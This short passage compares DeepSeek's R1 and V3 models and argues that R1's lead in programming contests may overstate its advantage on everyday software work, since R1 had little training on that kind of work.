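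The limited evidence from early 2025 suggests that the jump is exaggerated, since R1 led V3 by much more in programming contests than in everyday software work. But DeepSeek had trained R1 very little on everyday software work, so the results could differ for models with more of that training.
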